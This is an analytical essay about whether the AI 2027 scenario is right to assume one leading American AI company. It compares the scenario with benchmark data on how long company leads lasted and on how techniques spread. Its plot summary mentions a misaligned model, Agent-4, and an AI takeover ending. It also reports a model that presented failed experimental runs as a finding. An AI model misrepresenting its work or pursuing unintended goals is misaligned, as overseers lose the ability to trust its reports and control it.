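# AI 2027's assumption of a single leading American AI company

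## What AI 2027 says about its leading company and the rivals

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows the development of artificial intelligence from mid-2025 to October 2027 and then splits into two endings, both of which lead within months to AI systems much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on 3 April 2025. The story centres on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is introduced as already ahead of its American competitors and its one serious Chinese competitor, DeepCent. Much of the later plot depends on OpenBrain staying ahead.

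*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a scenario in 2021 that held up unusually well. His coauthors include Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, who works on AI hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material as a readable narrative.

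*AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy but describes itself as "one of many possible futures". When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI of this kind, though their median dates were somewhat later. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". The AI Futures Project has since estimated that events are moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Later dates would not settle who is ahead or by how much.

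Both endings branch off in October 2027, after OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A committee of company executives and government officials votes 6–4 on whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they keep using it, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, they shut Agent-4 down and rebuild on a more transparent design, and a small committee ends up with a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible course, and recommend neither ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they recommend a verified slowdown with "multiple companies across multiple countries", which is nearly the opposite of having one company in the lead.

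### How the authors measure speed and distance

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research. AI 2027 tracks the strategy's success with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help relative to the speed the same company would manage with humans only. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of research yields as much progress as a week and a half would without AI. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, explains the multiplier further.

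Algorithmic progress here means better methods, which get more ability out of the same computing power. AI 2027 attributes the other half of AI progress to added computing power ("compute"), which the multiplier leaves out. So when OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10, its overall progress speeds up only about fivefold. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments to run. It measures speed relative to human researchers and does not remove limits on progress. If human researchers would have exhausted a line of improvement in five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 exhaust it in 18 to 37 days.

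Takeoff is the period in which AI automates AI research and its abilities climb from human level to far beyond it. In AI 2027's race ending, this takes nine months. OpenBrain has an AI that outdoes its best coders in March 2027, one that outdoes its best researchers in August, and general superintelligence in December. With these systems, its AI research goes 4, 25 and 2,000 times as fast, respectively, as it would without AI help. AI 2027 says the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster.

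The distance between companies is harder to define because it can mean two things. The *lead* is the number of calendar months a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability at one moment, and it can grow while the lead stays the same if progress speeds up.

The gap between two companies also depends on whether one compares their released models or their internal ones, which only the company that built them can use. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that the true gap was more than a month, because OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 internally for some time before it released o1.

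### The rivals up to October 2027

AI 2027 first mentions the lead in a parenthesis in its chapter for late 2025. There, the AI Futures Project explains that it invented a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and that it imagines the other companies to be 3–9 months behind. It does not specify whether that gap is between released or internal models. Since other companies trail it, OpenBrain represents a single company rather than the whole American industry. Its competitors are pouring money into giant datacenters of their own to keep up.

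By early 2026, several competitors have released models that match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's best released model. One of these is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. Competitors therefore need only a few months to match OpenBrain's released models. OpenBrain already has a better model, Agent-1, in internal development, and responds by releasing it. Late in 2026 the others again seem to be catching up, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper to use. A customer inside the story would see a fairly tight race, with OpenBrain repeatedly releasing something it had in reserve.

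In January 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, partly because the model is dangerous and partly because the company would rather use it for research. OpenBrain also keeps its successor in-house: Agent-3, a superhuman coder that arrives in March.

The American rivals come back into view in July 2027, when they release AIs that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. That is a gap of about six months, but between the rivals' *released* models and OpenBrain's *internal* one. The rivals presumably have better models in-house as well, so the lead measured on internal models alone would be shorter, by an amount the authors never give. Taken literally, the passage even seems to put the rivals' products ahead of anything OpenBrain is selling that month. (One can't press this too hard, since the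 authors skip OpenBrain's minor releases for brevity.)

In AI 2027, the American rivals see that they are losing and lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its March model that is far better than anything else on the market. The rivals take no further initiative in either ending.

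In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI-relevant compute, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. OpenBrain's American rivals therefore still hold about half of the world's total. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, another supplement, predicts that the largest two or three AI companies will have 15–20% each. If so, at least one American rival has nearly as much compute as OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's advantage over it has to come from better algorithms and the internal models that help to find them.

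In AI 2027, the White House, worried about China, draws up a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain, whose share of AI chips would rise from 20% to 50%. It would do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted.

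DeepCent is the closest follower that the story identifies. In mid-2026 it was about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. By August 2027 it is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. It owes much of that position to Chinese spies, who stole Agent-2 in February and kept passing on algorithmic secrets for months afterwards. DeepCent has a tenth of the world's compute, and OpenBrain's American rivals together have five times as much, but they have no stolen model to start from.

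Before the vote in October, safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4, which has brought OpenBrain's multiplier to about 50. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. Nobody mentions an American competitor, although five American companies are still running their own projects, so the only race that affects the decision is the one with China.

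### What becomes of them in each ending

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which had reached a multiplier of 70, and replaces it with Safer-1, which has a multiplier of about 20. With the slower system, OpenBrain is losing ground to DeepCent, so in November 2027 the President negotiates with the other American companies. Their leaders distrust OpenBrain's safety record and want to keep their power, but they agree to a soft nationalization in return for a place inside the project. The President then invokes the Defense Production Act, which in effect ends work on artificial general intelligence at OpenBrain's five strongest American rivals, and OpenBrain buys most of their compute.

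OpenBrain's share of compute rises to 50%, as in the August plan. The remaining American compute would bring the share to 70%, but it sits in small clusters, runs critical services or is otherwise too hard to gather and secure. Much of the rivals' staff joins OpenBrain, and some of the rivals' executives join the committee that now oversees the AIs.

In this ending, OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent and regains it with the chips it gets from its competitors in the merger. By December the two companies have AIs of about equal ability, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. By February 2028 it is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. Its original 20% share would have given it only twice DeepCent's compute.

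The race ending contains no such scene. It does not mention another American AI company after the committee votes to continue, and the government never carries out the plan to take the other companies' datacenters. DeepCent falls to three months behind in November 2027, and OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, works its way into the American government and military. The Chinese and American AIs eventually make their own deal and have themselves replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival. If the August figures still roughly hold, companies other than OpenBrain own about half of the world's AI compute when the race ending begins. AI 2027 never explains what those companies do with it, or why their AIs have no part in the deal.

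### Three claims inside one assumption

The "OpenBrain assumption" combines three claims that can be judged separately, and the scenario supports them in quite different ways.

1. One American company has a lead of several months over every other.
2. That lead comes to matter more as AI takes over AI research.
3. The rivals are then absorbed, or they stop affecting what happens.

AI 2027 stipulates the several months' lead, but it gives a mechanism for the lead's growing importance. As OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithmic progress rises, each month of lead represents more progress. In early 2026, when the multiplier is 1.5, a follower six months behind is missing nine months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. The six months from January to the end of June 2027 contain 28 months' worth, counting two months at a multiplier of 3, three at 4 and one at 10. By October DeepCent is only two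 months behind, but those two months contain more than six years' worth if August counts at 25 and September at 50.

This is crude, since multipliers don't move in steps and the compute half of progress does not speed up at all. Still, it shows that OpenBrain's capability lead over DeepCent grows even though its lead in calendar months shrinks. That lead falls from about six months in mid-2026 to two in August 2027, and is back up to only three in November of the race ending. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about the public, saying that people who see only released models are already months behind, and that once AIs automate research, a few months become a "huge capabilities gap".

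A leading company could gain much less from its lead than OpenBrain does in AI 2027. AI 2027 stresses that OpenBrain's research is short of compute for experiments. Its rivals have plenty of compute between them. If the shortage slowed OpenBrain more than AI 2027 predicts, or if the rivals learned its methods quickly, a company six months behind might build its own superhuman coder in September 2027 and find OpenBrain further ahead than before but still within reach.

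It is also possible that a lead of several months would be decisive but that no company has one. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is AI Futures Project's own variant of the scenario, in which two American competitors enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. Automation might then separate the leading three from everyone else without separating them from each other, or it might turn one month into a commanding advantage. The outcome depends on how strongly automation widens a lead, which the size of the initial lead doesn't determine.

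OpenBrain's lead does not by itself explain why its rivals disappear, so AI 2027 needs a separate argument for that. A government could merge several equally advanced companies, so consolidation does not require a leader. OpenBrain could also be years ahead in ability and still face competitors with half the world's compute, paying customers, and strong reasons to go to court or to Congress. In the slowdown ending, the President buys those competitors off. In the race ending, nobody does, and the only basis for claiming that they stop mattering is that AI 2027 does not mention them.

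## How far ahead the leading American company has been

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals 3–9 months behind. To compare that with real companies, we can count the months between the leading model's release and another company's release of a model that scores as well. This method can't give the length of a lead until another company has caught up.

The most convenient scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to roughly 26 days of progress.

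### GPT-5 as a worked example

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The best model from any other American company was then xAI's Grok 4, which scored 146.9. Google was the first of these other companies to pass 150, with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, so OpenAI's lead in released models was 103 days, or 3.4 months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.03 points of 150 six days later, but Anthropic didn't pass 150 until February 2026. xAI also passed it that month, and Meta did in April, eight months after GPT-5.

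In AI 2027, no American rival ever overtakes OpenBrain's best model. In reality, Google overtook OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 when OpenAI's best model was at 150.3, and OpenAI took 23 days to regain the lead. This counts against the scenario, even though a lead of three to eight months seems to support it.

There are at least two other ways to do the sum. One is to look backwards and ask how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The other is to take the difference in scores and divide it by the usual pace of progress. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was first with GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1, and Google second at 153.1:

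- Dividing two points by 14 points a year gives a lead of 1.7 months.
- Looking backwards gives 20 days, because OpenAI had only passed Google's score on 11 December.
- Waiting for a rival to reach 155.1 gives 126 days.

These all describe the same industry on the same day.

### What a tenth of a point can do

The 126-day wait for a rival to match GPT-5.2 Pro depends on small differences in estimated scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 154.98 against GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07. Another tenth of a point would have ended the wait after 56 days. An earlier version of the index did show the wait ending then, because it put Opus 4.6 almost a point above GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's revised estimates of the same models changed the result for OpenAI's o3 even more. Grok 4 matched o3 after 84 days in the earlier version, but it falls 0.15 points short in the later one, where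 no rival catches o3 for 216 days.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals typically extend 1.5 to 3 points either side of a recent leading model's score, so differences of a tenth of a point are meaningless. It seems fairer to count a rival as level once it comes within, say, one point. The table gives both counts for every model that set a record between December 2024 and June 2026.

| Record-setting model | Released | ECI | First American rival to reach the score | Days until then | Days until a rival came within one point |
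|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | o3 | 16 | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | 84 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 | 29 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 42 |
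| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 86 |

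The median wait, and so the typical lead in released models, is about 100 days on the strict count and about 62 on the lenient one. The two counts differ by a single point of tolerance. The rows aren't independent, since Gemini 3 Pro alone ended four of OpenAI's records, and the last row mixes two versions of the index. For comparison, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

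The company in first place on the ECI changed six times between the release of o1 and that of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Decoder reported that the top spot had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Those figures are true of models, but they count OpenAI replacing its own o3 with o3-pro as a change.

### Different work, different leader

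A composite index averages over skills, and the companies are good at different things. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score so far on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. But on the ECI it was three points behind o3-pro, a gap of more than two months at the usual pace of progress.

The pattern was still there a year later. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke down Epoch AI's scores by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first overall, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. If the rate of roughly 14 points a year also holds for individual subjects, which it may not, OpenAI was just under two months ahead overall and between two and three months behind in software engineering. The second figure matters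 more for AI 2027 because OpenBrain's strategy depends on AIs that can code.

Companies can also pick the test that suits them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A month later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, pointed to benchmarks on which Sol beat Fable, such as Agents' Last Exam. Anthropic's lead on those tests had lasted 30 days at most. Sol scored more than a point below Fable on the ECI, where Anthropic's lead lasted until September.

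A company's measured lead can differ between versions of the same index. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), published by the French site Le Recul, traced a widely repeated 66-to-61 Anthropic victory to an outdated version of an independent index. The two models tied at 53 on the current version.

### The authors' own grade

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own forecast, says the race between the top American companies looks closer than predicted, with "more like a 0-2 month lead". The review covers events up to the end of 2025.

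They don't show how they got that range. It fits the ECI at their cutoff date if the lead is measured by looking backwards (20 days) or by dividing the gap by the pace of progress (1.7 months). It doesn't fit the strict waiting time of 126 days, most of which came after they wrote. The range also describes only the top two companies. Anthropic's best model at the end of 2025 was five points behind OpenAI's on the ECI, a gap of over four months.

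A reader of the grading thought that even 0–2 months overstated the lead. The reader wrote that the companies had concentrated on different things and were ahead in different areas, so it no longer seemed accurate to say that any of them was in the lead. The grading also didn't name the company it treated as the leader, which makes the grade hard to check.

The complaint about the missing name is fair, but the larger claim goes too far, at least for released models and general ability. An OpenAI model had the top ECI score on 500 of the 625 days between the releases of o1 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's lead on this average of many skills was usually small, and Anthropic was often better at software. Whether that counts as "leading" depends on which skills speed up AI research, which a general index doesn't show.

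### Would a lead of a few months come back?

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar objection soon after AI 2027 came out. Harms wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are notably different and were "largely within spitting distance of each other", and that OpenAI was no longer the clear front-runner it had once been. Harms thought it was very wrong to treat them as one front-runner with everyone else three or more months behind, and that doing so hid the racing between them, which is a big part of the story. Harms knew that AI 2027 predicted wider gaps as the best models helped to build better ones, but thought that followers would keep benefiting from the leader's progress, for instance when researchers change jobs.

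Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He replied that the AI Futures Project's war games do keep the companies separate, and that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as closer than he had realised. He still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess. The race might be close only because OpenAI had faltered, he said, in which case regression to the mean would give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

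Harms is right that OpenAI's early lead is gone. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no rival matched its ECI score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Google's PaLM 2, released two months after GPT-4, scored more than 11 points lower. No company has had anything like that margin over its nearest rival since. OpenAI still stayed in first place most of the time, as those 500 days show, but with a much smaller lead.

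Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. It can be expected only when there is a stable average and the present is unusual. In this history, the unusual period was surely GPT-4's year alone at the top. If so, the regression had already happened when Kokotajlo wrote, and it made the race closer.

On the lenient count, the first six record-setters in the table kept their lead for an average of 57 days and the last six for 61. On the strict count, the average fell from 107 days to 82. This rough comparison shows no sign of leads growing back and little sign of them vanishing. "A couple of months" is a good description of the normal lead in released models, but it fits 2025 as well as 2026, so no recovery is needed to explain it.

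This gives AI 2027 only limited support, because two months is below the bottom of the scenario's range, and a statistical tendency for some company to be two months ahead doesn't identify which one. Google and Anthropic both took first place from OpenAI during the period, and OpenAI took it back each time. In the scenario, OpenBrain has to be in front when automated research begins to produce results, and then stay there. Kokotajlo did say "a few years", though, so the period his forecast covers isn't over.

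### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a lead like OpenBrain's appeared on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. It called the model a step up over previous frontier models, in a field that was already advancing quickly.

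In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

Mythos was seven months ahead of trend, meaning that without it the best models would have reached the same level in roughly November 2026. A rival that is also ahead of trend would get there sooner, so Mythos's lead over OpenAI may be shorter. On some tests OpenAI caught up almost at once. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5 performing on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

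That doesn't settle when a rival caught up in exploitation, where Mythos stood out most. The firmest date is 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Since no score can be higher, a rival had matched Mythos Preview on that benchmark after at most 149 days, or just under five months. OpenAI may have got there earlier, with GPT-5.6 in July or with an unreleased model. A rival therefore caught up sometime between late April and early September, and for exploitation probably towards the end of that period.

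A lead of up to five months would be well inside AI 2027's range, but this lead was in only one skill. Claude Fable 5, the model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June, scored 162.5 on the ECI when the trend stood at 162.0. That put it about two weeks ahead of the trend in general ability.

Zvi argued at the time, in *Claude Mythos #3*, that Mythos was not a break in the trend, given its size and the months that had passed. In his view, the change was that companies could again make their models bigger. If so, a rival with enough chips could do the same, and OpenAI's quick recovery fits that explanation.

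### Models the public can't use

Ranking companies by their released models in spring 2026 would have greatly overstated OpenAI's lead and may have put the wrong company in front. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. The best released model from any other company was Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.9. At the usual pace, that gap amounts to a five-month lead, but Anthropic closed it in 47 days. It could do so because it already had Mythos Preview, which it had announced two weeks before OpenAI's launch.

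The distortion can also run the other way. OpenAI first published results for o3 in December 2024 and released it 117 days later. xAI caught up 201 days after the results were published, or 84 days after the release. But the longer figure compares an unreleased OpenAI model with a released xAI one, and xAI presumably also had Grok 4 in-house for a while before releasing it. A proper comparison needs both companies' internal dates, which companies seldom publish.

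For a time the gap between internal and released models seemed not to matter much. A reader of the February grading guessed that the public was getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies had them, and a reply on the AI Futures Project blog agreed and said the post should have mentioned it. Less than two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the public waited 63 days for a model of its class. The gap depends on decisions about safety, cost and strategy, so it can widen again quickly, as OpenBrain's does with Agent-2.

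### The end of 2026

By autumn the two leading companies were releasing models within about a week of each other. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so Fable 5.1 can have led the ECI for at most two days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later.

The rankings that month differed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Voss (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*. The two models were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design,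 finance and AI research. They too found Astra weak at software engineering.

The widest difference appeared on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. They failed in different ways. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic. Astra misconfigured a pilot experiment so that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

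In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with the new models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models she tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65%, but Fable 5.2 was now 17 points ahead of it, even though the two models had almost the same score on the index.

OpenAI hasn't yet closed the 17-point gap, so Anthropic's lead in months can only be estimated by comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's earlier ones. In mid-November, OpenAI's best model did about as well on these tasks as the one Anthropic had released on 1 September, which would put Anthropic about two and a half months ahead. This estimate uses only one organisation's tasks and assumes that the October and November scores are comparable, so it could easily be off by a month. The estimated lead is longer than the AI Futures Project's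 0–2 months and shorter than AI 2027's minimum of three. A different company led the ECI for most of the previous two years.

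## How techniques spread from one company to another

A follower catches up partly by having enough chips and partly through diffusion, the spread of methods and know-how from one developer to others by any route. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, Harms describes "slipstream effects" from researchers who change jobs, people chatting at parties, published results and espionage.

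A technique can spread as an idea, a recipe, code or tacit skill. An idea may fit in a sentence, such as "train the model to reason at length before it answers". A recipe adds the data, settings and order of steps that make the idea work, and code carries out the recipe. Tacit skill, which is harder to write down, lets an experienced team see early that a training run is going wrong. A rival that has only the idea must find the rest by experiment, which takes time and computing power.

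### Reasoning training after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. OpenAI said publicly that scores kept rising with more training and more time spent reasoning. It didn't publish the details of the training method, and it hid the full reasoning from users.

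Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, about three months after o1. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, 165 days after o1. These intervals are measured between model releases.

Learning the method may have taken much less time than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions hearsay that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the 165 days on other work, such as scaling the method up, testing the model and choosing when to launch it. The two weeks are counted from the announcement, however, not from the day OpenAI finished o1.

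Published papers can't explain much of this spread. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 when it released the model in January 2025, but Google had already released its own reasoning model, and xAI and Anthropic released theirs within about five weeks. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a new training run takes three months, so xAI and Anthropic had probably started theirs before DeepSeek's paper came out.

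The basic idea of reasoning models was hard to hide, since anyone who used o1 could see that it stopped to reason. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training technique, by contrast, may not be visible to outsiders at all.

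*Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In its account, one laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others then identify the key advances, replicate them and close the gap. On this view, a lead is largest just after a new kind of method appears, which is also when AI 2027's scenario depends on OpenBrain keeping its lead.

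### People who leave and people who talk

The fullest transfer happens when a person moves. A researcher who joins a rival brings ideas, recipes and tacit skill, and also knows what the old employer tried without success, which can save the new one months of experiments. The researcher may not legally take code or documents, but often doesn't need them. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, estimated that around 1,000 people at a leading American company had fairly broad access to its algorithmic secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. To steal a useful share of a month's secrets, a spy would need to get out only about a kilobyte, or some 150 words. Stealing a model's trained parameters would mean moving two terabytes. (Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but it's two billion.)

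Researchers often move between AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data firm Zeki of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic, within a day of each other. Others start their own companies. David Silver, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

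Employees don't move evenly between AI companies. Zeki counted 22 arrivals for every departure at Anthropic in 2025 and 5.7 at OpenAI, while DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. An earlier study by the investment firm SignalFire, which Fortune (2025) covered, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. A company that many people want to join learns more from its rivals than they learn from it, which would help a company like OpenBrain, at least while it stays popular.

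A single well-placed employee who leaves can be enough to pass on a technique, and even Anthropic loses people. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, according to Zeki. Combined with a ratio of 22 arrivals per departure, that implies around seven departures a year for every hundred people on staff at the start of the year. The estimate is rough because the growth rate is an average since 2022 and the ratio is for 2025.

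A job move can take months to arrange, and what the person knows starts to go out of date as soon as they leave their old job. Companies try to hold on to people and secrets with pay, shares, confidentiality agreements and lawsuits. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Axios adds that frequent departures can interrupt projects, so a leading company that loses a team to a rival may slow down while the rival speeds up.

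Employees can spread techniques through conversation without changing companies, though a conversation conveys less than a new hire does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI and security, who consistently ranked human sources as the top threat, including employees who reveal information in casual talk or at conferences. Tens of thousands of lines of training code are too much to explain in a conversation, but the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through a chat at a party. The experts assessed what could leak and didn't count actual leaks.

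In AI 2027, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and live with people from other AI companies as late as May 2027, and many of their secrets are "simple enough to relay verbally". The AI Futures Project treats this as a weakness that Chinese spies can exploit, but doesn't mention what the other companies learn this way. In a response to the scenario, Gatlen asked why DeepCent stays fairly close to OpenBrain while Anthropic and DeepMind "aren't even in the picture". Espionage explains DeepCent's position, but the American rivals have easier and mostly legal ways to learn the same things.

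### How much is public

A paper can teach a whole technique to every company at once. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies now withhold more of their research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Rivals have typically matched a record-setting released model in two to three months, so a paper published after six months will usually come out too late to have helped them catch up.

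It's hard to measure how much progress is public. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), comes closest to an answer. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how each model's score on a broad test depended on its training compute, release period and developer. They counted improvements at the same compute across all developers as shared progress, and a developer's consistently better scores than compute and date would predict as its "secret sauce".

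Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues found that shared and proprietary techniques contributed about equally to such gains. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance.

These results suggest that companies do have valuable secrets, but that the secrets have done more to make small models cheap than to put a company in front. That's awkward for AI 2027, where OpenBrain has to beat its largest American rival through better algorithms. There are some caveats:

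- "Shared" doesn't mean published, because a trick that spreads through hiring or gossip also raises everyone's scores.
- "Secret sauce" includes datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as algorithms.
- The estimate gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so it can't show how long a secret lasts.
- The data end in March 2025, when reasoning training was only six months old in public.

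### Copying from the outside

A released product shows rivals what is possible and sometimes roughly how it works. They can also train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. The best-documented case of outsiders reconstructing a system is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew the broad outline of the design, but not the exact architecture, what the training optimised or the tricks that made it work. Their system scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, possibly with about half the computing power. In this case, knowing the outline and that the problem was solvable helped a great deal, and the missing details perhaps accounted for the ten-point gap.

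Once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put a lot of effort into it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Rediscovery is quicker than the original discovery because the followers don't spend time finding out whether it is possible. They still need to run experiments, and even a follower that instantly understood a new method would have to train a model with it.

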